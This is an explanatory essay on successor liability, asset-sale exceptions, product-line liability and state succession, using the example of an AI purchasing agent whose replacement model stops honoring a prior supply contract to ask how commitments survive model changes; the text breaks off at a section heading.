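# Successor Liability and State Succession as Models for AI Commitments That Outlast a Model

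## What does it mean for a promise to outlive the party that made it?

Successor liability and state succession both deal with the problem of what happens when an entity takes on an obligation, by promising something or causing harm, and a different entity later replaces it or takes over what it had. Successor liability rules make the buyer of a business answer for the seller's debts and wrongs even though the buyer never agreed to. State succession is the replacement of one state by another in responsibility for a territory's international relations, and the law on it decides, among other things, which treaties the new state must keep. Lawyers call the earlier entity the predecessor and the later one the successor. The counterparty is whoever holds the claim, such as a supplier, an injured customer or a treaty partner. AI raises this problem in a new form because developers update, copy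 and retire models quickly, so a commitment made through one model can easily last longer than that model stays in use.

Suppose a furniture maker runs an AI purchasing agent, a program that finds suppliers, negotiates with them and places orders without a person approving each step. In January the agent promises a supplier to buy 10,000 steel brackets a month at $2.00 each for twelve months, and the supplier, counting on the order, buys its steel for the year. At the start of April, the furniture maker replaces the AI model inside the agent with a newer one. The agent keeps its name, email address, order records and authority to spend. By then the market price of the brackets has fallen to $1.60, and the new model, which has instructions to keep costs down, stops ordering and buys elsewhere. The remaining nine months of orders are worth $180,000 at the agreed price and $144,000 on the market,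 so the supplier loses $36,000 unless somebody honors the deal.

The supplier's natural complaint, "But you promised," and the natural reply, "that was the old model," are both too quick because each combines answers to several questions.

### Four questions

One question is whether the later entity is the same party as the earlier one. If it is, the obligation survives without a transfer or any other step. A woman who changes her surname, for example, still owes her mortgage.

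If the later entity is a different party, the law may or may not make it inherit the obligation. Whether the successor agreed to take on the obligation is a separate question, as is whether the counterparty agreed to accept the successor in the predecessor's place. The last question is whom the counterparty can actually force to pay or perform.

Whether a successor is the same party, whether it owes the debt, and whether the debt will be paid are separate questions. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan is neither the borrower nor the borrower's successor, yet the bank can collect from him. A company can be the same party that signed the contract and have no money left. A buyer can agree to take on a debt that no rule would have imposed on it. So even if a successor is "really the same thing," that doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay, and a successor that is a different thing may still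 owe the debt.

### Handing over a contract

In the simplest cases the parties arrange the handover themselves. Contract law then treats the benefit of a contract and its burden differently.

Assignment transfers a right to receive something. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights* quotes the definition in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, the holder of a right shows an intention to transfer it, the holder's own right ends in whole or in part, and the recipient acquires it. If the furniture maker owes the bracket supplier $20,000 for a month's delivery, the supplier can assign the debt to a bank, and the furniture maker then pays the bank. The furniture maker can't block the assignment, because it owes the same sum as before. For the same reason, under section 2-210 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute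 that governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, an assignment fails if it would materially change the other side's duty, increase its burden or risk, or reduce its chance of getting what it bargained for. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Delegation of Performance; Assignment of Rights*.

Delegation concerns the burden. A party that owes a performance may have someone else carry it out, unless the contract forbids this or the counterparty has a substantial interest in the original party doing the work, as when someone commissions a portrait from a particular painter. But under the same section, the delegating party stays liable for the duty and for any breach. Otherwise a debtor could escape a debt by delegating it to someone with no money. When a newcomer takes over "the contract" in general terms, the statute normally treats its acceptance as a promise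 to perform, which the counterparty can enforce directly. The counterparty then has two parties to pursue, and it may also demand assurances that the newcomer will perform.

Only novation releases the original party. It replaces one party to a contract with another, with everyone's consent, and ends the old duty at the moment it creates the new one, so strictly speaking the new party inherits nothing. In a 2012 passage quoted in Stonegate Legal's *Novation of Contract in Australia*, the High Court of Australia explained that a new contract replaces the old one, and that it is a mistake to describe the new party as succeeding to the earlier party's rights.

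In *Barton v. Perryman* (1979), the Arkansas Supreme Court split over how clearly a counterparty must consent before it loses its claim on the original party. The Perrymans had sold a house trailer and its lot on installments. The purchase agreement passed to the Bartons in 1974 and from them to the Blacks in 1975, each time with the Perrymans' written consent. The trailer then burned down uninsured, and the Perrymans sued both the Bartons and the Blacks for the balance. All the judges accepted that someone who hands over a contract stays liable unless there is a novation. The majority inferred one from the circumstances. The Perrymans had drafted the forms, charged $100 for the paperwork, and insisted that the Blacks pay them $410.15 directly toward the price. In the majority's view, they had chosen to deal with each new buyer and had released the previous one.

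Justice Fogleman's dissent is hard to answer. He argued that a seller who consents to a new debtor does not thereby release the old one, because the new debtor is ordinarily just additional security. If approving a transfer released the previous buyer, a seller who sensibly insisted on approving transfers would be worse off for doing so. He also cited earlier Arkansas decisions requiring the intention to release to be beyond doubt. The majority's result may well have been fair to the Bartons, given who wrote the ambiguous forms, but it depends heavily on those facts. The dissent is the safer guide to the general rule, which is that a counterparty keeps its claim against the original party when it merely goes along with a replacement.

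### Buying a company

A business can also change hands as a whole, and the form of the deal determines whether its debts move, stay put or are left behind. Cantú and Goldberg (1988), in *Products Liability*, distinguish three forms.

When one company absorbs another in a merger, the absorbed company ceases to exist and its debts pass to the survivor automatically, by statute. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 259 of the corporation law governs this transfer. *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025) attaches "all debts, liabilities and duties" of the merged companies to the survivor, and creditors can enforce them as if the survivor had incurred them. Creditors don't have to agree, and they can't object on the ground that they never chose to deal with the survivor. When banks or trust companies merge,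 their appointments as trustee or executor also pass to the merged bank, but anyone with an interest may ask a court to decide whether that bank should keep serving or be replaced. The legislature seems to have thought that a debtor is easier to replace than someone in a position of trust.

In a share purchase, by contrast, the buyer acquires the company's shares from its shareholders. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts and debts, so neither has to be transferred. The debts affect the new owner only indirectly, by reducing the value of its shares.

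In an asset purchase, the buyer acquires a company's property and business but not the company itself. The buyer gets the machines, inventory, brand and customer list, while the seller keeps its legal existence, the money from the sale, and its debts. In Leannais v. Cincinnati (1977), a federal appeals court said that in most American jurisdictions, a buyer of assets generally does not take on the seller's liabilities. Courts have made exceptions, chiefly for buyers that agree to take on the debts and for sales that are fraudulent, amount to mergers, or merely continue the seller's company in a new form. If the buyer wants some of the seller's contracts, it takes them by assignment and delegation, and the seller remains liable on them until each counterparty releases it.

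From the outside, all three deals can look identical, with the same workers making the same goods under the same name. But Cantú and Goldberg complain that an injured person's chance of recovery depends on which form the lawyers chose. In their example, a widget malfunctions and injures a customer after its manufacturer has sold the business and dissolved. The buyer still sells the identical widget under the original trade name, but the customer has nobody to sue. Ordinary creditors are better protected because a company must settle its known debts before it dissolves. That requirement doesn't help people whose claims arise after the sale.

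### Continuity and succession of states

International law similarly distinguishes state continuity from state succession. In continuity, the same state persists, with its rights and duties, through a change of government, territory or constitution. Succession involves a different state. According to Zimmermann and Devaney (2019), in *State Succession in Treaties*, the dividing line is whether title to territory changes. A state therefore remains the same state after a revolution or coup, under military occupation, and even without a functioning government. Treaties made before a revolution still bind the state afterward, so the new regime does not need to inherit them. The nearest company-law equivalent is a share purchase, which puts new people in control of the same legal person.

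The question of inheritance arises only when territory passes from one state to another, part of a state secedes, a state breaks up, or states unite. Some lawyers have argued that all treaties pass to the new state, and others that none do, which is the clean-slate rule. Zimmermann and Devaney think neither principle works across the range of cases, and they describe actual practice as largely pragmatic and case by case. The default for an absorbed state can also be the opposite of the one in company law. When the German Democratic Republic joined the Federal Republic in 1990, its treaties in principle lapsed, whereas all the debts of a company absorbed under Delaware law survive.

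A breakup can involve both continuity and succession. After the Soviet Union dissolved, other states and the International Court of Justice generally treated Russia as its continuator, the one state that remains the same legal person as the state that broke up. For the other former republics, the question was what they had inherited. An agreement between the old state and a new one that treaties will pass does not by itself bind the other parties to those treaties, just as a debtor and its replacement cannot release the debtor without the creditor's consent. Enforcement is much weaker than in domestic law, though. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, so a state may clearly have an obligation that no court can enforce.

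### What changes when an AI model changes

An AI model like the one inside the purchasing agent consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers first set these numbers in pretraining, a long stage that starts from random values and uses enormous amounts of text. They then adjust the weights in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that shifts the model toward some behavior. Fine-tuning can change the weights slightly or drastically, but it always starts from the existing ones.

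In distillation, a developer trains a second model, often a smaller one, to imitate the first model's outputs, which passes on behavior but not weights. Copying produces exact duplicates of the weights, and any number of them can run at the same time. A new pretraining run starts from random values, so the resulting model shares no weights with the old one, though it may share training data, engineers and a brand name. A model's lineage is the chain of training, fine-tuning, distillation and copying that links it to later models.

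Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, draws such lineages as a graph, with versions of a system as points and modifications as arrows between them. He does not assume that modifications are reversible, and he allows a trait of the original to have no descendant, one, or several. That makes the graph a fair picture of states and companies too, which also split and vanish. He deliberately proposes no test for which descendant counts as the original. An engineer can document the history of the weights, but somebody has to decide on other grounds whether to treat one descendant as the same party.

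The supplier also dealt with more than a model. An AI agent is a model together with the software, memory, tools and permissions through which it acts. Its operator, here the furniture maker, is the person or company that runs the agent and can change the model inside it. A deal struck by email does not normally alter the model's weights. The deal is stored in the agent's order records and the supplier's inbox. If the furniture maker keeps those records, an entirely unrelated model can read the promise, but if it wipes them, the agent has no trace of the deal even when the model is unchanged.

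### What "the model is bound" can mean

AI systems are not legal persons today. The law treats them as things, like cars and dogs, and traces their effects back to people and companies. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, discusses the possibility of changing this for very advanced systems. It says that AI systems currently "can neither be sued or prosecuted" (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, also starts from the premise that AI systems are not legal persons. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it adds that people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to the use of AI in a range of contexts.

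"The model is bound" can be shorthand for saying that a person or company behind the model owes something. It cannot mean that the model itself owes something, in the way that "the company is bound" means the company does. If the agent's promise counts in law as the furniture maker's own, the furniture maker owes the supplier nine more months of orders or the money, and replacing the model affects that debt no more than replacing a purchasing clerk would.

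It can instead be a claim about engineering, that the agent is built so that whichever model runs inside it finds the open commitments in the records and keeps them. This property is useful even where the legal claim is sound, since the supplier would rather sell brackets than sue for $36,000. But it needs its own evidence. Shkrob treats whether a trait such as honesty survives a modification as an empirical question, to be settled by examining the modified system. Whether an agent keeps its promises after a change of model is also an empirical question. Before April, the furniture maker could give the new model the old order book and the instruction to keep costs down, and see whether it still places the supplier's order.

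## When does the buyer of a company's assets take on its debts?

The buyer usually doesn't take on the seller's debts, and the seller's creditors have to collect from the seller. Most American states recognize four traditional exceptions. The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the debts, if the sale was a de facto merger, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or if the sale was a fraud meant to escape the debts.

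### Why the debts normally stay behind

Long (2023), in *Asset Sales Under Texas Law*, gives two reasons for the rule. People should not answer for wrongs they did not commit or contracts they did not make, and companies could not easily sell their property if debts came attached to it. He borrows an example from the law professor John Matheson. A man hits a pedestrian, and the next week he sells his $10,000 car for $9,500 while still owing a bank $9,000 on an unsecured loan. The pedestrian later sues for $1 million. Nobody thinks the bank or the pedestrian can collect from the car's buyer.

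For creditors, the more important reason is that the sale price replaces the assets. In *Cargo Partner AG v. Albatrans, Inc.* (2003), Judge Sack of the federal appeals court in New York pointed out that a seller who gets a fair price has cash, or something else of roughly equal value, to pay creditors with. If creditors could also collect from the buyer, they would have more to draw on than if the sale had never happened.

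That argument works only if the sale price stays where creditors can reach it. Creditors can still pursue a person who has sold his car, but a company can sell everything it owns, hand the money to its shareholders and close, which leaves creditors with a valid claim against a company that has no assets.

### Agreeing to take on the debts

Most purchase agreements list the debts that the buyer will pay and exclude the rest. A buyer that accepts all of the seller's debts may also inherit its exposure to lawsuits in a particular place. Société Générale, a French bank, had acquired all the assets and liabilities of the Lebanese Canadian Bank. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Is ‘Successor Jurisdiction’ About To Become a Thing?*, New York's highest court ruled in April 2024 that Société Générale had also inherited the Lebanese bank's "jurisdictional status", meaning its exposure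 to being sued in New York.

A buyer can also take on a debt by its conduct, without a written promise. If it tells a creditor that it will pay an invoice from before the sale, or starts paying that debt in installments, a court may infer that it accepted the debt. Carrying on the business is not enough. In a case before the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, a buyer called Wampler had kept the seller's New England broker, Devine, which claimed that the severance penalty in its old contract still applied. The court found no evidence that Wampler had accepted every term of that contract by keeping the broker, and it would not supply a term that the two had failed to negotiate. Past Paper Hero's summary of *DeJesus v. Bertsch, Inc.* describes a similar result in a federal court in Massachusetts in 2012. The buyer had taken on the obligations it needed to keep the business running, but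 not liability for injuries from before the sale. In both cases, the creditor needed evidence about its own debt, not just about the seller's debts in general.

### Sales that amount to mergers

The doctrine of de facto merger prevents companies from getting the effects of a merger without its debts by calling the deal a sale of assets. Courts look at four factors:

- **Ownership.** The seller's shareholders end up owning part of the buyer.
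- **Winding-up.** The seller stops trading and dissolves as soon as it legally and practically can.
- **Operating debts.** The buyer takes on the debts it has to pay to keep the business going without interruption.
- **Operations.** The managers, staff, premises, assets and general business stay the same.

All of these except continuity of ownership are common when a whole business is sold. A buyer normally wants the staff and the premises, pays the suppliers it depends on, and leaves the seller with nothing to run. So if a creditor can win without showing continuity of ownership, many buyers of whole businesses could be liable for the seller's debts.

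Massachusetts gave creditors the more generous answer in *Cargill, Inc. v. Beaver Coal & Oil Co.* (1997), in an opinion by Justice Marshall. Beaver sold heating oil to homeowners and owed its wholesaler, Northeast, $254,660.75. In August 1989 it sold nearly all its assets to Citizens Fuels for about $1.1 million in cash, a promissory note and Citizens' agreement to pay certain debts. Northeast had heard that the proceeds would easily cover what it was owed, but on the day of the sale it learned that it would get nothing. Citizens kept Beaver's name, offices, trucks, telephone numbers, general manager and staff, and apparently never told customers that the business had been sold.

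The state's highest court made Citizens pay. Marshall wrote that "no single factor is necessary or sufficient", but found that all four were present. Beaver still existed on paper, but it had stopped trading and sold off its assets, which was enough to meet one of them. Marshall counted ownership as continuous because Beaver's only shareholder, Michael Viano, had acquired 12.5 percent of Citizens and a seat on its board. He may have bought those shares with money from the sale, and Marshall acknowledged that this was not shareholder continuity "in its fullest sense".

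New York makes it harder to hold the buyer liable. In Cargo Partner, the shipping company Chase-Leavitt owed Cargo Partner about $240,000 and sold all its assets to Albatrans in return for a declining share of the profits from its old business for five years, with $250,000 in advance. Its only shareholder, Alison Leavitt, was to stay on as an employee but received no shares in Albatrans. Judge Sack held that under New York law a buyer of assets does not owe the seller's contract debts unless there is continuity of ownership. In a merger, the owners of both businesses become joint owners of the combined business, whereas in a sale the seller's owners give up their property for a price. Leavitt's contractual right to some future profits did not make her an owner.

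New York's own courts have mostly gone the same way, although some of their opinions describe the factors as mere indicators. According to a court decision reproduced by the law firm Goldberg Segalla, the First Department, the state appeals court that covers Manhattan, considers continuity of ownership essential but not enough to establish a merger. In a case described in New York Appellate Digest's *Plaintiff Did Not Demonstrate the Continuity of Ownership Element* (2018), another department of the same court refused to let a creditor of one company collect from a second company because there was no continuity of ownership.

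The two states' rules differ less in practice than in wording. Marshall found some continuity of ownership in Cargill, so her statement that no factor is necessary did not decide the case. In DeJesus, the federal court applying Massachusetts law found no de facto merger because the seller's shareholders had kept no stake. Courts that require continuity of ownership sometimes accept very little of it. Gary Matsko's 2018 Business Law Today article *De Facto Merger* describes one federal appeals court that accepted a 4.5 percent holding and another court that accepted shares in the buyer's parent company.

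Marshall and Sack disagree about why the exception exists. Marshall emphasized that Citizens had taken all the benefits of Beaver's business and presented itself as the same enterprise, so an unpaid supplier deserved protection. Sack was concerned with parties who disguise a merger as something else. His view is better for ordinary contract debts, because a buyer that pays a fair price hasn't received anything at the creditors' expense, even if the business looks unchanged. Cargill was still rightly decided on his view, because Beaver's owner kept an eighth of the business, and Beaver and Citizens chose which old creditors to pay, favoring those who would go on dealing with Citizens.

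### How much ownership is enough?

Pennsylvania's courts have had to decide what counts as ownership when a seller's owner gets something other than shares. In *Campbell v. WeCare Organics LLC* (2025), Judge Olson of the state's Superior Court considered a claim by Jonathan Campbell, who had hauled material for the waste company WeCare and was owed $120,472. In October 2016, WeCare agreed to sell much of its business to Denali Water Solutions. WeCare's founder, Jeffrey LeBlanc, who held an indirect 30 percent stake, received cash and a job as Denali's president. The trial court thought this arrangement amounted to continuity of ownership and that WeCare had become an "assetless shell", and entered judgment against Denali for $180,647, including interest and costs.

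The Superior Court vacated the judgment. It relied on *Fizzano Brothers Concrete Products, Inc* (2012), in which Pennsylvania's highest court considered two companies that had no shareholders in common but employed the same two key people, who were the main owners of the asset on which both businesses depended. Under that decision, a creditor with a contract claim needs "some sort of" proof of continued ownership. The ownership need not take the form of shares, and a promissory note might be enough. Olson held that a salary and a cash payment did not meet even this flexible test. LeBlanc could buy up to 1 percent of Denali's publicly traded stock, but he had received no stake in exchange for his interest in WeCare.

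Denali did not dispute that it had kept most of WeCare's operations going and taken on many of its debts. It was unclear whether WeCare had wound up promptly. WeCare had kept some customers and equipment, and in March 2017 it wrote to its vendors that it was "gearing up" for the busy season. It was defunct by August 2020, but nobody had established when it stopped doing business. The case therefore went back to the trial court, and Denali may still have to pay.

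The law firm Stradley Ronon advises buyers not to pay in shares, notes or employment contracts, and to let the seller keep part of its business. This is sound advice for buyers but may do little for creditors, because a few leftover contracts can help show that the seller kept trading even if they never earn enough to pay its debts.

### The same company under a new name

Mere continuation covers cases where the owners of an indebted company set up a new one, move the business into it and abandon the old one. Under the traditional test, as Matsko describes it, a creditor must show at least that both companies have the same directors, officers and shareholders and that only one company is left after the sale. Delaware's courts require the buyer to be the same legal entity as the seller, so carrying on the same business is not enough.

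The exception overlaps with de facto merger, and Sack noted that some courts treat the two as one. In *Milliken & Co. v. Duro Textiles* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained that both theories focus on whether one company has become another in order to get rid of its debts. The old Duro company, which faced a judgment of about $8.75 million, had changed its name and leased its real estate to the new one. The new company was liable even though the old one survived as a landlord, because the textile business had moved to the new company.

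A recent New York decision loosened the test considerably. Hunter Boot USA, the American arm of the British boot maker, rented office space in Manhattan. After its parent company failed in 2023, Marc Fisher LLC bought its footwear stock and fixtures, and Authentic Brands Group bought its trademarks and other clothing. Neither buyer took on the lease, and the landlord sued both. New York Appellate Digest's *This Breach of Contract Action Was Based upon a Lease* (2025) quotes the First Department's list of considerations in *Avamer 57 Fee LLC v. Hunter Boot USA LLC*, which omits common ownership. The court listed whether the buyer received substantially all the assets, whether the sale effectively extinguished the seller, whether the buyer took the same or nearly the same name, whether it kept some of the officers, directors or employees, and whether it continued the business.

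The majority let the landlord's claim go ahead. Two justices dissented, arguing that a company cannot continue as two separate buyers. The court decided only that the landlord's allegations, if true, would support a claim, so nobody has yet found the buyers liable. Still, *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* (West, 2026) rightly objects that nearly any sale of an entire business would meet the five considerations. The landlord apparently conceded that there was no continuity of ownership and so no de facto merger. If the same facts can still support a claim of mere continuation, New York's ownership requirement protects buyers only against claims of de facto merger.

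Whether the seller survives can still decide a case. In the New York Appellate Division's *Barth v. Wishner* (2025), a patient sued two NYU health organizations over a doctor's alleged sexual abuse in 2006, arguing that they had succeeded the medical group that employed him. The court, a different department from the one that decided *Avamer*, dismissed her claim against them. Their documents showed that they had not taken on the group's liabilities or consolidated with it, and that the group had survived the transaction.

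### Sales meant to defeat creditors

The fraud exception covers transfers that the parties make to keep property away from creditors. Texas's fraudulent transfer statute, which Long quotes, applies when a debtor acts "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud any creditor". People rarely admit to that, so courts infer it from suspicious circumstances known as badges of fraud. The Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted in its current or an earlier form, lists eleven of them. Among other things, a court may consider whether the debtor:

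- transferred the property to a relative, director or other insider
- kept possession or control of it afterward
- concealed the transfer
- had already faced a lawsuit or the threat of one
- transferred substantially everything it owned
- received much less than the property was worth
- was insolvent, or became insolvent shortly afterward

One badge of fraud proves little, since even an honest company that sells everything because it can't pay its bills is insolvent, has probably heard from its creditors' lawyers, and is disposing of all its assets. A low price or a secret sale to the owner's brother is much harder to explain innocently. In Avamer, according to West, the fraud theory failed because there was no evidence of a price below market value, concealment or any other badge of fraud.

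Proof of a fraudulent transfer typically lets creditors recover the property or its value, but it doesn't necessarily make the buyer a successor. A buyer that received assets worth $50,000 more than it paid would not owe the seller's $1 million debt for that reason alone. Pennsylvania also has an exception for sales made without adequate payment and without any provision for the seller's creditors. Because the state lists it separately from fraud, a creditor can invoke it without proving what the parties intended.

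### Which state's law applies?

The same sale can leave a buyer liable for the seller's debts in one state but not in another. In Texas, a buyer owes only the debts that it expressly takes on, although creditors can still use fraudulent transfer law. Long explains that the legislature wanted lawyers to be able to rely on the form of a deal. Delaware recognizes de facto mergers but sets narrow conditions. The seller must transfer all its assets, the buyer must pay in stock that goes directly to the seller's shareholders, and the buyer must agree to take on all the seller's debts, which makes the doctrine almost unnecessary.

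Buyers can't simply choose one of these states' laws in the purchase agreement. In *Successor Liability* (2024), Jenkins quotes the law firm McDermott Will's advice that courts usually apply the standard of the state where the liability arose. The state of incorporation and the law named in the agreement usually don't control. This makes sense, because the creditor never signed the agreement. A buyer of a company with unpaid suppliers in ten states may therefore face several tests for one purchase. In Campbell's dispute, WeCare and Denali were both New York companies with their main offices in the same New York town, but Campbell's work was in Pennsylvania, and the court applied Pennsylvania law.

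The Texas statute protects buyers from the debts of a "domestic entity", meaning one organized under Texas law, whereas the usual approach depends on where the debt arose. If a Texas company leaves a supplier unpaid in Massachusetts, the buyer will rely on the statute and the supplier on Cargill.

### One sale, paid for in two ways

Suppose Ruth Hale owns all the shares of Hale Printing, a business worth $600,000. It owes $100,000 to its paper and ink suppliers and $800,000 to a publisher whose contract it broke. Corwin Press, which is worth $2 million and has different owners and directors, buys all of Hale Printing's assets. In return, it takes over the suppliers' bills and pays $500,000. The agreement excludes the publisher's claim. Corwin keeps the name, premises, manager and staff. Hale Printing stops trading that day and soon dissolves, and Ruth Hale retires.

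If Corwin pays $500,000 in cash, Hale Printing gives the money to the publisher, who is still owed $300,000 and sues Corwin for it. If Corwin instead pays in new shares worth $500,000, or 20 percent of the enlarged company, Hale Printing passes the shares to Ruth Hale and then dissolves. The publisher has received nothing and sues Corwin for the full $800,000.

Assumption fails both times, because Corwin excluded the claim and has done nothing to suggest that it would pay it.

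The form of payment matters for de facto merger. In the cash sale, the publisher can show that the seller wound up and that the buyer took on its operating debts and continued its operations, but it can't show continuity of ownership, so it loses in New York. In Massachusetts it could quote Cargill's statement that no single factor is necessary, but it would probably lose there too, as the injured plaintiff did in DeJesus. In the share sale, all four factors are present and the publisher should win in both states. Sack gave almost this example of a likely de facto merger: a buyer that pays in its own stock, takes on the seller's liabilities and continues the business while the seller dissolves. Corwin would still not be liable in Delaware and Texas, because it never agreed to pay the publisher.

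Under the traditional test for mere continuation, the publisher loses in both versions. Corwin had its own shareholders and directors before the sale, and even when it pays in shares, Ruth Hale owns only a fifth of it and has no seat on the board. Under the considerations in Avamer, the publisher's suit would probably survive an early motion to dismiss in both versions, because none of those considerations concerns how the buyer paid.

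The cash sale shows no fraud, because Corwin paid a fair price and the money went to a creditor. The price in the share sale was also fair, but Hale Printing then gave the shares, its only remaining asset, to its owner, Ruth Hale, for nothing while it owed $800,000. That transfer has several badges of fraud, and the publisher could try to recover the shares from her.

In the share sale, recovering the shares would give the publisher $500,000, the same amount it received in the cash sale. De facto merger would give it $800,000, more than the whole printing business was worth, and Corwin would have spent $1.4 million in cash, shares and debts on a $600,000 purchase. Ruth Hale would bear a fifth of the excess through her shares. Corwin's other shareholders would bear the rest, although they had paid a fair price and received none of the money that the publisher lost.

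## Who answers for defective products after the manufacturer is sold?

In most states, often nobody does. If the manufacturer sells its assets, pays its known debts and dissolves before its machine injures someone, the injured person usually can't collect from the manufacturer or the buyer.

Courts developed the general rule that protects such buyers, and its four traditional exceptions, mainly to deal with business creditors. But in 1963 California adopted strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if nobody proves that it was careless. Crouch (1977), in *The Extension of Products Liability to Corporate Asset Transferees*, described the resulting conflict between protecting injured people and keeping business sales predictable. Michigan and California each responded to this conflict with a new theory that made some buyers pay.

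### Michigan: did the business carry on?

In July 1969 Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press at work. His employer had apparently bought the press second-hand the year before, and it carried the name of the T.W. & C.B. Sheridan Company. In April 1964 the company that made it had agreed to sell its entire business, including its name, to Harris-Intertype for $6.38 million in cash. Harris set up a new subsidiary under the old name. The original company renamed itself Nadirehs, and in early May it paid the money out to its shareholders and dissolved.

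Turner sued Harris and the new Sheridan. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the two companies were "corporate strangers" to the press. A de facto merger normally requires the seller's owners to become part-owners of the buyer, but Harris had paid cash.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976) reversed that ruling and dropped the ownership requirement for product injuries. Justice Williams reasoned that the form of payment makes no difference to the injured person, who has nobody else to sue once the maker is gone, and little difference to the companies, which need to estimate future claims to agree on a price in any kind of deal. He also doubted that continuity of ownership meant much in practice, because the seller's shareholders often receive only a small part of the buyer, and the people who owned the company when it built a machine may have sold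 their shares long before the company sold its business.

The other three factors for a de facto merger remained as guidelines: continuous operations, the seller's prompt winding-up, and the buyer's acceptance of the operating debts. Williams also gave weight to whether the buyer presents itself to the public as the same company. Harris had argued that it needed the Sheridan name to keep the goodwill it had paid for, and that "there must be continuity in the eyes of the public". Williams took this as good evidence for Turner. Lawyers call this test continuity of enterprise because it depends on whether the business carried on, whoever owned it. The ruling sent the case back to the trial court and did not itself make Harris pay.

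Justice Coleman, dissenting, pointed out that Harris had paid a fair price, which was enough for the creditors who existed at the time. The purchase agreement did not require the old Sheridan to dissolve. She thought the problem was that Turner's claim arose years after the money had gone to the shareholders. This is a strong objection to blaming Harris for the missing remedy, but a weaker one to Williams's other argument, that a company which sells presses on Sheridan's reputation should also answer for Sheridan's presses.

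The two arguments supported different outcomes in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Foster v. Cone-Blanchard Machine Co* (1999). The unguarded spinning rod of a machine built in 1943 had caught a worker's hair and torn off her scalp. Pneumo Dynamics had bought the machine's maker in 1963, dissolved it, and sold the product line to Cone-Blanchard in 1972. Pneumo Dynamics was still in business under another name and paid the worker $500,000 to settle her claim. She also wanted damages from Cone-Blanchard.

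The majority held that Turner protects people who have nobody else to sue, so a claim against the successor fails if the predecessor can still pay. It might not fail if the predecessor survives only as an empty shell. Justice Brickley, dissenting, thought the test under Turner was whether the defendant was essentially the same enterprise that had made the machine. If it was, he thought it should be liable whether or not someone else had already paid.

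The majority's reading fits the Turner opinion better, because Williams repeatedly assumed the seller was gone. But the majority never asked whether $500,000 covered the worker's losses. A settlement usually reflects the risk of losing at trial, so an injured person can settle with a predecessor for much less than their losses.

According to Kuney's *Successor Liability in Michigan*, Foster also made the test stricter by turning Turner's three guidelines into requirements, and an injured person must now prove all three.

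### California: did the product carry on?

Herbert Ray fell from a ladder in a university laundry room in Los Angeles in March 1969. The Alad Corporation had made the ladder, but in July 1968 it had sold its factory, stock, name and goodwill to Lighting Maintenance Corporation. The buyer paid a little over $207,000 in cash, including payments to Alad's main shareholders for consulting and for agreeing not to compete. The contract required Alad to dissolve as soon as practical and to help the buyer set up a new company, also called Alad Corporation. The old company filed its dissolution papers in August 1968, almost seven months before Ray's fall.

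The factory closed for about a week to count inventory, then went on making the same ladders from the same designs with the same workers. The same sales representatives sold them to the same customers. Apart from a redesigned logo, nothing showed that the business had changed hands.

In the California Supreme Court's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), Justice Wright found that none of the four traditional exceptions applied. The price was adequate, nobody had tried to cheat creditors, and the companies had no shareholders, directors or officers in common. He refused to stretch the exception for mere continuation to cover the case. Instead, the court created a separate exception for strict liability claims. A company that takes over a manufacturing business and goes on making its line of products must answer for defective units that the seller made. This is the product-line theory, and Wright gave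 three justifications for it:

- **The lost remedy.** The sale and the dissolution that followed had left Ray with no practical way to collect from the old company. It had been free to distribute its assets once it had dealt with its known debts, and product liability insurance usually covers only accidents that happen while the policy is in force.
- **Spreading the risk.** The new Alad had the old designs, records and workers. It could estimate how often old ladders would fail, buy insurance or set money aside, and add the cost to the price of new ladders.
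- **Goodwill.** The new Alad profited from the old company's reputation, which the old company could not have enjoyed without also being liable for its ladders.

Many courts have rejected this reasoning. *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly* (Campbell 2017), published in a journal for defense lawyers, collects their objections. These courts argue that an injured person loses the remedy when the maker dissolves, not when someone buys its assets. That is often true, but not in Ray, where the purchase contract required the dissolution. Courts also object that insurers may not cover products that another company made, and that small manufacturers can't raise prices when they compete with large ones. Wright assumed that the new Alad could get insurance, but the opinion contains little evidence of this.

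Another objection is that the buyer has already paid for the goodwill, so liability makes it pay twice. This is persuasive when a court first imposes the rule on a buyer who didn't expect it, but less so once buyers know the rule and can offer a lower price.

### Where the product-line theory stops

California's courts have kept the theory narrow. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc.* (1999), decided by the California Court of Appeal, the owner of an apartment complex sued over landslide damage to two of its buildings. An engineering firm had certified the site and later sold all its assets to Professional Service Industries, which hired the firm's two owners and all its staff. The trial court thought a jury could find all three of *Ray*'s justifications present. The owner still lost because its claim was for negligence, or careless work, and *Ray* rested on the policies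 behind strict liability for products.

The appeal court admitted that in many respects the difference between the two kinds of victim didn't matter, but it refused to extend Ray because companies need to know in advance what they are buying. The boundary is clear but produces an odd result. A person injured by a product can recover from the successor without proving that anyone was careless, while a person who can prove carelessness recovers nothing from the successor if no product was involved.

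Courts have since disagreed about how closely the successor's product must match the old one. The law firm Butler Snow cites a 1987 California case in which the theory did not apply because the successor supplied only replacement parts, and a 1998 Georgia case in which it did not apply because the successor had changed the design.

K&L Gates' *Recent Appellate Opinion Offers Litigants Reason to Revisit the Application* (2025) contrasts two asbestos cases. In a 2024 Pennsylvania case, a company was liable for talcum powder that its predecessor had sold under the same brand, although the company argued that its own powder came from a different, asbestos-free source. In August 2025, a Washington appeals court held that a successor is liable only if its own version of the product also contains asbestos.

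The Pennsylvania result is closer to Ray. Wright never asked whether the new company's ladders had the same defect, and goodwill earned with the old product is just as valuable to a successor that has since made the product safer. The Washington rule rewards successors for removing a hazard, but it disadvantages people whom the old product has already harmed.

### The same sale under both tests

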